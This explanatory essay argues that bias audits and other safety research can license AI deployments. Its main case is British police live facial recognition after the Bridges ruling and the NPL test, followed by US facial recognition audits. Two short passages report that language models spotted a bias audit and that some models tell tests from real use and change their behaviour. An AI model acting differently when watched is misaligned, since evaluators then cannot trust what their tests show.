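# When safety research legitimizes AI deployments that would otherwise be prohibited

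## Whether to deploy and how to deploy: the two questions

Safety work on artificial intelligence (AI) is research, testing and engineering done to measure or reduce the harm AI systems cause. It also affects which systems are deployed, meaning put into real use, either by release to the public or inside an institution such as a bank or a police force. Legislators, judges, company boards and developers sometimes hold a system back because of a known fault. Once researchers repair the fault, or show that it is small, that reason goes away. The barrier that kept the system out of use may be a law, a court ruling, a moratorium, a company rule or the developer's own reluctance. The licensing effect of safety work is the part of its influence that comes from making a deployment acceptable to the people who decide on it.

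*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), a satire written as an ordinary conference paper, illustrates how this can go wrong. In it, a company turns old people into food. An algorithm picks people with few social ties, a vision system checks that they look over 60, and drones collect them. Focus groups dislike the idea, so the company calls in researchers, who assess the system for fairness, accountability and transparency.

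The fairness test shows that the system selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender but only 1.1% of white non-binary people. To correct this bias, the engineers add data on 3,000 more people, after which the rate for every group lies between 41.2% and 56.9%. The rate for the white men stays the same, so the correction consists entirely of killing more people in the other groups. For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object. For transparency, it lists the variables behind the decision, including the number of birthday cards the person received. The fictional researchers end up confident that "nothing data ethicists would ask of us has been missed".

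The researchers have answered how to use the system, including what balance of errors to accept, what right of appeal to offer, and what to disclose. They have not asked whether anyone should use it at all. This mistake is easy to make. The researchers wrote down people's objections in a form they could test, then addressed each one until none remained. That justifies deployment only if the list of objections was complete, and it never included the objection to killing people.

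Real systems are harder to judge, partly because the two questions overlap. An objection to a system can be conditional (it should not be used until it works equally well for everyone) or unconditional (it should not be used even if it works). A good test result is a proper answer to a conditional objection but not to an unconditional one. For example, the bias test that preceded the return of live facial recognition cameras to British streets addressed unequal error rates, not mass surveillance. Many critics hold both objections, so it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

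Safety research also tends, by its nature, to address how to deploy a system rather than whether to deploy it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines the field as all work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, including bias and privacy violations as well as catastrophe. The paper observes that such work is largely about how to prevent some outcome when people develop and deploy a system. This work assumes that the outcome is harmful and can be measured. That approach is poorly suited to questions about who holds power over whom, and by what right.

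### What the tests can and cannot show

A bias audit tests whether a system's errors or outcomes differ between groups of people. It can reveal unnoticed differences and measure them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites the example of Twitter, which opened its image-cropping algorithm to outside testers in 2021. The testers and Twitter's own staff confirmed that the algorithm favoured white faces, and Twitter mostly stopped cropping images automatically that year. An audit can therefore lead a company to withdraw a system as well as help justify deploying it.

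An audit that finds no bias covers only the setting tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five language models, asking them to judge applications in hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic difference that survived statistical correction. Yet the advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect they measured. When the audit was undisguised, the models identified it, unprompted, as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran warn against treating their null result as a fairness certificate.

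Averages can also mislead. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited the whole hiring process at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 records pairing candidates with vacancies. It found parity between men and women overall, but in mid-salary jobs women were shortlisted at 79% of men's rate. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, did not appear in the records. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools but not of the process around them. The paper cites a 2024 count in which only 5% of the employers covered had posted an audit, so although 96% of the published audits reported passing scores, that is very little evidence about the employers that published nothing.

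Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm, to find its weaknesses before others do. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, since the next attacker may have more time or a better idea. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends red-teaming for finding the limits of a system's safe behaviour, to inform decisions on whether to deploy it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a review which concluded that red-teaming cannot properly assess the harms that arise once people use a system in real social settings. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can also distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that red-teaming is adjustable enough to become "security theater",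 which companies can cite in response to public concern.

Interpretability tools are methods for explaining why a model gave an output or what happens inside it. Simple tools show which parts of the input most affected the output, while mechanistic interpretability tries to trace the model's computation. Either may reveal that a model relies on something it should not, such as a postcode that acts as a proxy for race. Neither can show that a decision should be based on the variables the tool lists, as in the example of the drone that counts birthday cards.

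The explanations are also partial. A developer who offers a regulator a complete explanation of a large model is claiming more than the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have achieved. Anthropic's team long aimed at a full account of how models work, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that it now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

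### Bias as a diversion

The worry about licensing effects took shape in arguments over bias. In *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Powles and Nissenbaum made three complaints about the rush to remove bias from AI. The first was that bias is a social problem, so computation will not reach its causes. The second was that reducing bias can itself cause harm. If facial recognition works badly on women of colour, adding their faces to the training data helps to perfect an instrument of surveillance and exposes those same women to it. Their third and most urgent complaint was that the focus on bias diverted attention from whether to build a system at all. Companies presented the spread of AI as inevitable, and admitting to bias was a "strategic concession" that gave them a flaw they could promise to work on.

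Boing Boing's *Second wave Algorithmic Accountability* (2019) retells an example of such backfiring from Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Chinese facial recognition had worked badly on people of African descent until an African government shared its driving-licence database with Chinese researchers. The Chinese state could then identify and round up Black people in China as easily as anyone else. The story is second-hand, but in it, as in the mulching tables, equal treatment meant that the system reached more people.

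The complaint that work on bias takes attention away from whether to deploy is harder to establish. It assumes that people would otherwise spend that time on the question of whether to deploy, but sometimes a finding of bias leads them to ask it. By the end of 2019, San Francisco, Oakland and two towns in Massachusetts had banned facial recognition. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI*, published that December, traces the wider backlash to a 2017 project by Joy Buolamwini of MIT, who found that the major systems performed poorly on female and darker-skinned faces.

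Frank Pasquale, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, described two waves of research in his late 2019 essay for the LPE Project, *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*. First-wave researchers try to improve existing systems, while second-wave researchers ask whether anyone should use them at all and, if so, who gets to govern them. With a mental health app, first-wave researchers check whether its language data covers people with different accents and ways of describing themselves. Second-wave critics ask whether the app will replace human therapists with cheap and limited software. With lending apps, first-wave researchers look for bias in the credit scores, and second-wave critics ask whether some borrowers are better off without the loan. Pasquale points to Kenya, where small loans through mobile apps have cost as much as 100% a year.

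Pasquale considered the two waves largely complementary. The first had made the public aware of what was wrong with these systems, and the second had slowed deployment enough for the first to make repairs. But he expected some clashes, for example over facial recognition. People who want equal error rates would want more minority faces in the databases, and people who find the technology oppressive would resist adding them.

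Keyes and Hutson, with new co-authors, have since extended the complaint to language models in *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a parody of pluralistic alignment, the effort to make models reflect the differing values of different communities. Their fictional company surveys 32 communities on whom they would like to see mulched, discards the complaints as outliers, and trains a model to match the answers. In its published results, the share of each group killed comes within four percentage points of the local preference. In a serious footnote, Hong and colleagues say they do not think all alignment work is evil. They object to treating the design of values as a technical problem if that framing can make harmful systems acceptable.

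### The case for licensing on safety evidence

Axios called the two camps of 2019 "bias-fixers" and "bias-blockers". For the blockers, it quotes the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, who wants developers to ask first whether a tool is necessary. For the fixers, it quotes the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who argues that discrimination by an algorithm is easier to discover and fix than discrimination by a person. That comparison matters because if a city bans hiring algorithms, people will still make hiring decisions, and nobody can test a recruiter for discrimination by sending them 40,000 near-identical applications.

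The blockers can reply that the tools don't work, whether or not they are biased. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, also in Axios, says that tools that supposedly predict social outcomes such as job performance are "AI snake oil", because nobody can predict those outcomes well. Equal selection rates don't answer this objection, because a coin toss would also produce them.

The fixers' best precedents come from medicine and aviation. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that it is safe and that it works. The purpose of that evidence is to get the drug licensed, and nobody thinks worse of a clinical trial for it. The reasons for refusing a drug can also stop applying. The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s, when the drug was causing severe birth defects in thousands of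 children elsewhere. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, under strict controls that included pregnancy tests, and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The drug was still as dangerous to a foetus, but the controls had made the residual risk, the risk that remains after the safety work, low enough to accept. A permanent ban would have shortened some cancer patients' lives by months or years.

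Regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. The cost of this ban was mostly financial. In November 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration let the plane fly again, after Boeing had rewritten the flight-control software and the agency had set new training requirements for pilots. If the repair was sound, a longer grounding would have cost airlines and passengers a lot of money for little gain in safety. The same reasoning applies to AI. If a system reads scans more accurately than the doctors a hospital can hire, keeping it out leads to deaths it would have prevented, even though nobody can identify which patients it would have saved.

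A drug regulator, however, requires the applicant to show a benefit for a particular disease, and weighs that benefit against the harm. Drug approval therefore answers most of the question of whether to deploy, which a bias audit does not. The question is also easier to answer for myeloma, because hardly anyone objects to treating it. Where people dispute the purpose itself, doctors do not let better technique settle the matter. The American Medical Association's code of ethics forbids them to take part in executions, however painless they could make the method.

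### Five questions for each case

It is thus not wrong in itself for safety research to make a deployment acceptable. Whether the evidence justified the deployment depends on the details of the case, which can be identified by asking five questions.

1. What was the barrier? A statute that forbids all use and a developer's unease about error rates call for different evidence. If there was no real barrier, the system would probably have gone into use anyway, and the safety work licensed nothing.

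2. What did the safety work show? The answer should give the result and the conditions of the test, so that a reader can set them against the claims people later made from them.

3. Who commissioned it? *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing language models, warns that companies may choose to audit only the measures on which they do well. When the FAA first certified the 737 MAX, it left part of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

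4. Which objections did it leave unanswered? The terms of funding for the Barcelona audit confined it to bias and fairness, so Galdón-Clavell listed privacy as a possible risk and did not measure it. The supplier of the search software also kept its matching method secret from both the agency and the auditors.

5. What was deployed afterwards? It may be the system that the researchers tested, or a larger one that borrows its good name. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) uses the term "audit washing" for a poor audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system. Even an honest improvement can lead to much wider use and more harm in total, if it leaves the system in the "dangerous valley" where deployment pays for the developer but is still a net loss for society.

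## British police facial recognition: a bias test and the return of live cameras

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a list of people the police want to find. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used it since 2016, and South Wales Police since 2017. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had never checked whether its software was biased by race or sex. South Wales Police paused its deployments, and it and the Met commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. South Wales Police cited the results in April 2023, when it announced that the cameras would return.

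A later judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), describes how the Met's system works. Before a deployment, officers choose photographs of wanted or missing people for a watchlist, and the software converts each face into a set of numbers. It does the same for people who walk past the cameras and compares each face with those on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above a preset threshold triggers an alert. A specially trained officer then looks at the two images and decides whether to act. If there is no alert, the software immediately deletes the passer-by's numbers and blurs their face on the operator's screen.

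The police must choose the threshold, and every choice leads to some mistakes. Two photographs of the same person differ in light, angle and expression, while two strangers sometimes look alike. A lower threshold therefore finds more of the people on the watchlist but raises more alerts about people who are not on it. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), the report of the NPL test, reports this trade-off for a watchlist far longer than any the police use. At a threshold of 0.64, the software recognised watchlisted people on 79% of their walks past the cameras and raised no false alerts. At 0.56, it recognised them on 94% of walks but raised false alerts on 1.15% of walks by people who were not on the list.

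A longer watchlist produces more false alerts, because each extra face is another chance of a coincidental match. The false-alert rate is a share of the people who walk past, not of the alerts. If 30,000 people pass a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist, even a false-alert rate of 1 in 3,000 means ten false alerts and at most ten correct ones, so at least half the alerts will be wrong.

### The Bridges ruling

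Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near South Wales Police's cameras twice, in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020) estimates that the force scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, nearly all of them belonging to people who were not on a watchlist either.

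Bridges won on three of his five grounds. The judges held that the force's rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. They found its data protection assessment deficient because the force had assumed that the cameras did not infringe anyone's right to privacy. They also held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies may affect different groups.

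Bridges lost on the ground most closely related to whether the police should use the cameras at all. The judges held that the use was proportionate because they thought the benefits were potentially great and the effect on him was minor. They declared that the force had acted unlawfully but did not order it to stop. The force could therefore use the cameras lawfully if it wrote clearer rules, redid its assessment and made a proper enquiry into bias.

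The Court of Appeal's full judgment in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020) explains why the force's existing assurances about bias were inadequate. The force said it would stop someone only if a police officer agreed with the match. The judges answered that people also make mistakes about faces, and that in any case the force could not learn from this safeguard whether its software was biased.

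One of the force's constables, Dominic Edgell, had reviewed 290 alerts from 2017 and 2018, of which 208 were false. The alerts were wrong for 66% of the men and 82% of the women, partly because the software kept matching women to two people on the watchlist with unusually generic faces. Edgell found almost no difference by ethnicity. He classed the people in 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones as "white north European". He concluded that he had seen no bias.

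The judges saw that Edgell's analysis was flawed because he knew who had triggered alerts but not who had walked past without triggering one. If 1.5% of false alerts concern minorities, the software may be less or more likely to flag them falsely than other people, depending on their share of the crowd. Nobody could check the crowd's makeup afterwards, because the system deletes the data of everyone it does not match. This deletion protects privacy, and the court regarded it as crucial, but it also prevents anyone from checking for bias using ordinary deployments.

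A witness for NEC, the manufacturer, said the company had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnicities, but NEC would not release the details, for commercial reasons. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University who gave evidence for Bridges, said that without those details he could not tell whether the software was biased. The judges accepted that NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but said the force still had to satisfy itself about possible bias.

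The judges noted that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased. But the equality duty concerns process, and the force had to take reasonable steps to find out. A competent test would therefore largely satisfy this part of the ruling whatever the result, as long as the force took it seriously.

### The NPL test

The NPL solved Edgell's problem by sending people of known ethnicity, sex and age past the cameras. It recruited 405 volunteers, mostly through film-extras agencies, and used police cadets for the under-18s. In July and August 2022 the volunteers joined the crowds at five real deployments, three on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. Each volunteer walked past the cameras repeatedly, and staff scanned a barcode on the volunteer's badge after every walk.

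The NPL then replayed the video through the software. It put the volunteers on the watchlist in one run to measure how often the software recognised them, and left them off in another to measure how often the software mistook them for someone else. Each measurement used about 4,000 walks.

To make rare mistakes common enough to count, the NPL added about 178,000 "filler" photographs of people the Met had taken into custody, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. The Met's real watchlists had all been shorter than 10,000, so Mansfield divided the false-alert rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a list of 10,000. The table gives his results, including a second run at 0.60 in which the NPL relaxed the settings that decide which faces in the video are clear enough to use.

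| Threshold | Correct recognitions | False alerts, 178,000 images | Estimated false alerts, 10,000 images | Volunteers falsely matched (Asian / Black / White) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | under 0.004% | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.60, relaxed face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% | 4 / 3 / 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 4 / 11 / 0 |
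| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 8 / 22 / 3 |

The headline figures come from the relaxed run at 0.60, the software's default threshold. The correct recognition rate was 89%, and about 1 in 6,000 passers-by triggered a false alert with a 10,000-image watchlist. With the 1,000-image lists more typical of South Wales, the estimated false alert rate falls to 1 in 60,000.

This was a big improvement on the Met's trials of earlier versions, in which the software recognised 72% of people on the watchlist and raised a false alert for about 1 in 1,000 passers-by, with watchlists of only 2,000 to 4,000 people. On the busiest day of the test, about 38,000 people walked towards the cameras on Oxford Street. About 38 of them would have triggered a false alert at the old rate, compared with about six at the new rate, even with a much longer watchlist.

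The Met used Home Office money to pay for this test of police equipment, and it also supplied the server, the software licence, the custody photographs and the cadets. But there is little sign that this distorted the work. The NPL followed international standards for biometric testing, two outside groups reviewed the analysis, and Mansfield published enough detail for critics to use his tables against the police.

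The test also had limits, most of which Mansfield lists. All five days were bright and sunny. The NPL photographed the volunteers within a day or so of filming them, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. The NPL left people of mixed ethnicity out of the comparison between groups and did not test how well officers judge the alerts.

### Seven false matches

The software was clearly biased at low thresholds. At 0.56, it falsely matched 33 volunteers, 22 of them Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks. Mansfield recommended that the police use a threshold of 0.60 or above where they could. At that level, he found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups and judged the software equitable.

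Pete Fussey, a criminologist who led an independent review of the Met's early trials, objected that all seven people whom the software falsely matched at 0.60 were from ethnic minorities. The table shows that four were Asian and three were Black.

If the software were unbiased, the chance of all seven false matches falling on Asian or Black people would be about 1.5%. The NPL did not publish this probability, and the calculations here are the author's own. White volunteers made 45% of the walks, Asian volunteers 26% and Black volunteers 29%, so each false match would have had a 55% chance of falling on an Asian or Black person, and the chance of all seven doing so would be 0.55^7. If the three groups had been equal in size, the chance would have been (2/3)^7, or about 6%, but only the filler photographs were balanced in this way.

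That is below the 5% level at which the NPL had decided to call a difference significant. Mansfield nevertheless reports no significant imbalance at 0.60, and he does not name the test he used for false alerts. All seven people were also between 21 and 30, an age group that made 26% of the walks. If age made no difference, the chance of that would be about 1 in 12,000, yet Mansfield judged the software equitable by age as well. If the Asian and Black volunteers were younger than the White ones, age could explain part of the ethnic pattern, but the published tables do not show the volunteers' ages by ethnicity.

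Seven people are too few to prove much. If one of them had been White, the chance of a result at least that lopsided would have been about 10%, and Fussey's point would have been much weaker.

The same shortage of data undermines the claim that there was no bias. Chance could plausibly explain a difference that is "not significant", but the difference may still be real. With seven false matches in total, the result would be significant at the 5% level only if none of them involved a White person. If the software misidentified Asian and Black people twice as often as White people, that would happen only about 9% of the time. Even if it misidentified them five times as often, the test would miss the difference about two times in three.

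Under one of the NPL's criteria, a system's performance is "equitable" if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a smaller test is easier to pass.

The NPL also considers a system equitable if the differences between groups are too small to matter in practice, which is a more sensible criterion. This is a good defence for South Wales. With a 1,000-image watchlist, Mansfield estimated that fewer than 1 in 30,000 people in each group would trigger a false alert, even at a threshold of 0.56. The defence is weaker for the Met. With a 10,000-image watchlist and a threshold of 0.60, he estimated the rate at about 1 in 4,300 for Black men and below 1 in 10,000 for White men.

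The Met replies that it sets its cameras to a threshold of 0.64, where the NPL recorded no false alerts for anyone. This is a strong reply, because a threshold that prevents nearly all false alerts protects everyone. But the software recognised people on only 79% of walks at 0.64, compared with 89% at the lower threshold of 0.60, so the police cannot claim both the higher recognition rate and the absence of false alerts.

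The absence of false alerts in 4,000 walks also doesn't show that when false alerts do occur, they affect everyone equally. The Met's annual report for the year to September 2025 counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces, and eight of the ten people were Black. The overall rate is extremely low, though it relies on officers noticing and recording their mistakes.

### How the police used the result

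The police described the result more confidently than Mansfield had. In a statement printed in the South Wales Chronicle's *Commitment to facial recognition technology reaffirmed* (2023), Jeremy Vaughan, the chief constable of South Wales Police, said the study "confirms" that the force's use of the technology "does not discriminate". ITV News said in the headline of *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) that the report had found "no risk of bias". Nation.Cymru was more careful in *Welsh police force to resume use of controversial facial recognition technology* (2023), reporting minimal discrepancies for race and sex at certain settings.

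The public record suggests that the cameras would probably have come back without the study, at least in London. The Met had moved from trials to full operational use in January 2020, and four of the five deployments at which the NPL filmed its volunteers were ordinary Met operations. Biometric Update's *UK police claim study support to resume live facial recognition deployments* reports that both forces said the study had given them the confidence to resume. But the Met was already using the cameras on Oxford Street while the NPL was collecting its data.

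South Wales Police did pause its use of live facial recognition, but it resumed trials before the study was finished. Jacques's *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology* (2022) reported that the force would restart trials in Cardiff to make sure that the system did not breach equality requirements. Cardiff Journalism's *South Wales Police deploy controversial facial recognition cameras in Cardiff* (2022) describes the first of these, in March 2022, a year before Mansfield finished his report. The force needed some deployments to test the system under real conditions. The study allowed it to move from trials back to routine use.

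The bias test was also only one of several changes made in response to the Bridges ruling. The Open Rights Group's *South Wales Police state their case for using facial recognition* recounts the force's own list of them. The government amended its code of practice for surveillance cameras, the force rewrote its policies on who could be on a watchlist and where the cameras could go, and the College of Policing published national guidance. These three changes addressed the parts of the ruling unrelated to bias.

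The Met used live facial recognition at the coronation of King Charles III, in what the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversaw police use of surveillance cameras, believed was the largest such deployment in British history. Afterwards, six weeks after the NPL published its report, he wrote in *The Commissioner discusses the new era for live facial recognition* (2023) that the "question is no longer about whether the police should use it", but about how to make sure that they use it well.

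The Commissioner did not mention the NPL study or bias, though this looks like an example of a bias test turning one question into the other. He had stopped asking whether the police should use the cameras because they already did. He also argued that criminals and terrorists were using the technology too, and that victims would not forgive the police for refusing a tool that might have helped. But he called the oversight of such surveillance incomplete and incoherent, and he complained that the government was about to scrap the only legal code that dealt directly with the cameras.

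The NPL test mattered more to people who had to defend the cameras in public or in court, because it gave them an answer to the one objection about bias that a court had upheld. A policy document on the UK Parliament's website sets out plans to help police forces use live facial recognition more, and its first reference is the NPL test.

### A search tool that failed its test

If police forces use bias tests to decide what to deploy, they should stop using a system that gets a bad result. In December 2025 the Home Office published a National Physical Laboratory (NPL) test that gave a bad result for the facial search tool in the Police National Database. Officers use this tool after a crime to compare a picture, such as a still from a security camera, with custody photographs. This retrospective facial recognition used a different algorithm from the live cameras.

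At one of the settings the NPL tested, the tool returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. These gaps are too large to attribute to a small sample.

The police had known about the bias for some time. That month, the Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported that police leaders had ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces then complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and the leaders reversed the order. The operators of the live cameras faced the same trade-off between reducing bias and getting more matches.

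Forces kept using the tool. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) announces a replacement algorithm that forces can start to introduce in 2027. Officers look at the search results before acting on them, but the Bridges judges had already held that a human check does not satisfy the equality duty.

British police forces gave the tests more weight as evidence for deploying facial recognition than as evidence against it. A good result helped to bring back live cameras, but forces kept using a search tool for at least a year after a test showed it was biased. There is a case for keeping the search tool for a while, because it has presumably helped to solve serious crimes and a detective who receives a false match can rule the person out before approaching anyone.

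The Home Office describes the replacement as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". A test can show at most that any bias is probably smaller than some stated amount, not that there is none.

### The Thompson and Carlo ruling

In February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with young people at risk of violence. The software had matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Holgate and Farbey record that the officers doubted the match but still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

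A fairer algorithm might not have helped, because brothers of any ethnicity can look alike. The human check was supposed to catch this kind of mistake. The officers suspected the software was wrong but left it to Thompson to prove it.

Thompson went to court with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Met paid him a settlement over the original claim and wrote a new policy, which both claimants then challenged. The new policy allows live facial recognition in three situations: at crime hotspots or places where missing people are likely to be, at protected sites and large events, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. A crime hotspot is an area a few hundred metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the police district.

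On 21 April 2026, the High Court dismissed the claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*. The judges found that the new policy had clear rules about why, where and against whom the police could use the cameras, which the South Wales policy had lacked.

The claimants did not ask the court to decide whether the cameras were acceptable, though supporters may cite the ruling as approval. They did not argue that live facial recognition was unlawful in principle or that its use was disproportionate. They also brought no claim under the equality duty, so the court never examined the NPL study as the Bridges judges had examined Edgell's figures. Holgate and Farbey stressed that the merits of the technology were not their concern. They also declined to consider the permanent cameras that the Met had recently installed in Croydon, in south London, because it would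 have been speculation to say what these might lead to.

The most important objection to the cameras, their scale, is difficult to bring before a court. Critics of mass surveillance object that the police check millions of innocent people to find a few hundred suspects. In Bridges, the judges held that the effect on one innocent passer-by was negligible, and that it did not weigh more because the police scanned many other people too. They said that weighing the effect was a matter of judgment, not multiplication. If each scan counts for almost nothing and the court does not add them up, no number of scans will make the cameras disproportionate. Whether or not this reasoning is good law, it leaves the question of scale to Parliament.

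### Growth, and the plans of November 2026

South Wales Police scanned around 500,000 faces in two years of trials. The Met scanned more than three million in the year to September 2025. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) reports that the Met's scans led to 962 arrests, roughly one for every 3,000 faces, for offences including rape.

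Of the two main harms, false alerts have become less common, while the scanning of people who have done nothing wrong has increased. At the error rate of the Met's early trials, three million scans would have produced about 3,000 false alerts, but the Met reported ten. Better software and a higher threshold have reduced the number even though the police use the cameras far more. The NPL test contributed to this achievement by showing the police which thresholds to avoid. But every deployment scans more people who have done nothing wrong, and even perfectly accurate software would not reduce that harm.

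It could even be greater, because accurate cameras are easier to justify, so the police can use them more widely. Nobody has measured how much of the growth since 2023 is due to the NPL study. The arrests, the falling cost of the technology and the government's enthusiasm would probably have produced much of it anyway.

The Home Office has invested £11 million to triple the number of camera vans available to forces in England and Wales. It reports that the fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and that crime there fell by 10.5% compared with the year before. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because the Home Office does not say how crime changed in similar places without cameras.

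Police use of facial recognition can be controversial even when the matches are correct. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. Police had also identified the other 79 correctly but did not arrest them. People will disagree about whether this was an excellent use of the cameras or harassment, which a bias audit can't resolve.

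On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced a new law on facial recognition. It would require police use to be proportionate and intelligence-led, so that officers use the cameras only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. Forces would need independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the framework will also cover other public bodies and should help the police adopt new surveillance technologies.

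The plans would fix real weaknesses. They would make independent testing a legal requirement instead of something a force arranges after losing in court, and a watchdog with the power to seek an injunction might have acted on the biased search tool. But the condition about wanted people is less strict than it sounds, because officers in a busy part of a large city can nearly always believe that someone on their list could be nearby.

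Civil liberties groups had asked for a law, though not necessarily this one. In *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), Big Brother Watch complains that facial recognition has spread through police forces without any specific legislation. In its response to the same consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, Liberty objects to children being on watchlists and wants limits modelled on the European Union's AI Act.

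William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the government's plans, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, and who will decide whether each use of the technology is effective and acceptable. The government intends to answer in a Police Reform Bill. Members of Parliament will then be able to debate whether the police should scan crowds at all, but by then forces will already have vans, fixed cameras and thousands of arrests to cite.

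## American police facial recognition: from audit to ban to accuracy standard

A bias test helped live facial recognition return in Britain. In the United States, research on bias in facial recognition software first helped persuade cities to ban police from using it, and Virginia later drew on that research to set the terms for allowing it again. American police mostly use the technology after a crime, as British officers use the Police National Database, but they may search driving-licence photographs as well as mugshots. The software returns a list of possible matches, and an officer decides whether to investigate any of them.

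### Gender Shades

The best-known audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female, not facial recognition. About 80% or more of the people in the existing test sets had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final judgment of each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers classed the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker.

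In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the share of people in each group whose sex the software got wrong.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
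| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

With only two possible answers, a coin toss would be wrong half the time. Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people tested but accounted for more than 60% of each product's errors. The products' overall accuracy, between 88% and 94%, hid this disparity.

The same pattern appeared in the South African photographs, which were sharp and consistent and showed people with a wide range of skin types. All of Microsoft's errors in that subset were on photographs of darker-skinned women. The lower average quality of the African photographs therefore seems unlikely to explain the gap.

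The researchers sent their results to the three companies, all of which released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that the new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women were between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points lower, though IBM's was still about 17%. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and that of Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.5%. Two companies are a small comparison group, but the contrast suggests that public embarrassment caused much of the improvement.

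Amazon was selling its software to police at the time. It objected that guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognising a face, which is true.

### The NIST study

At the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested facial recognition itself. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, they ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. The photographs were mugshots, visa and immigration portraits, and pictures taken at border crossings.

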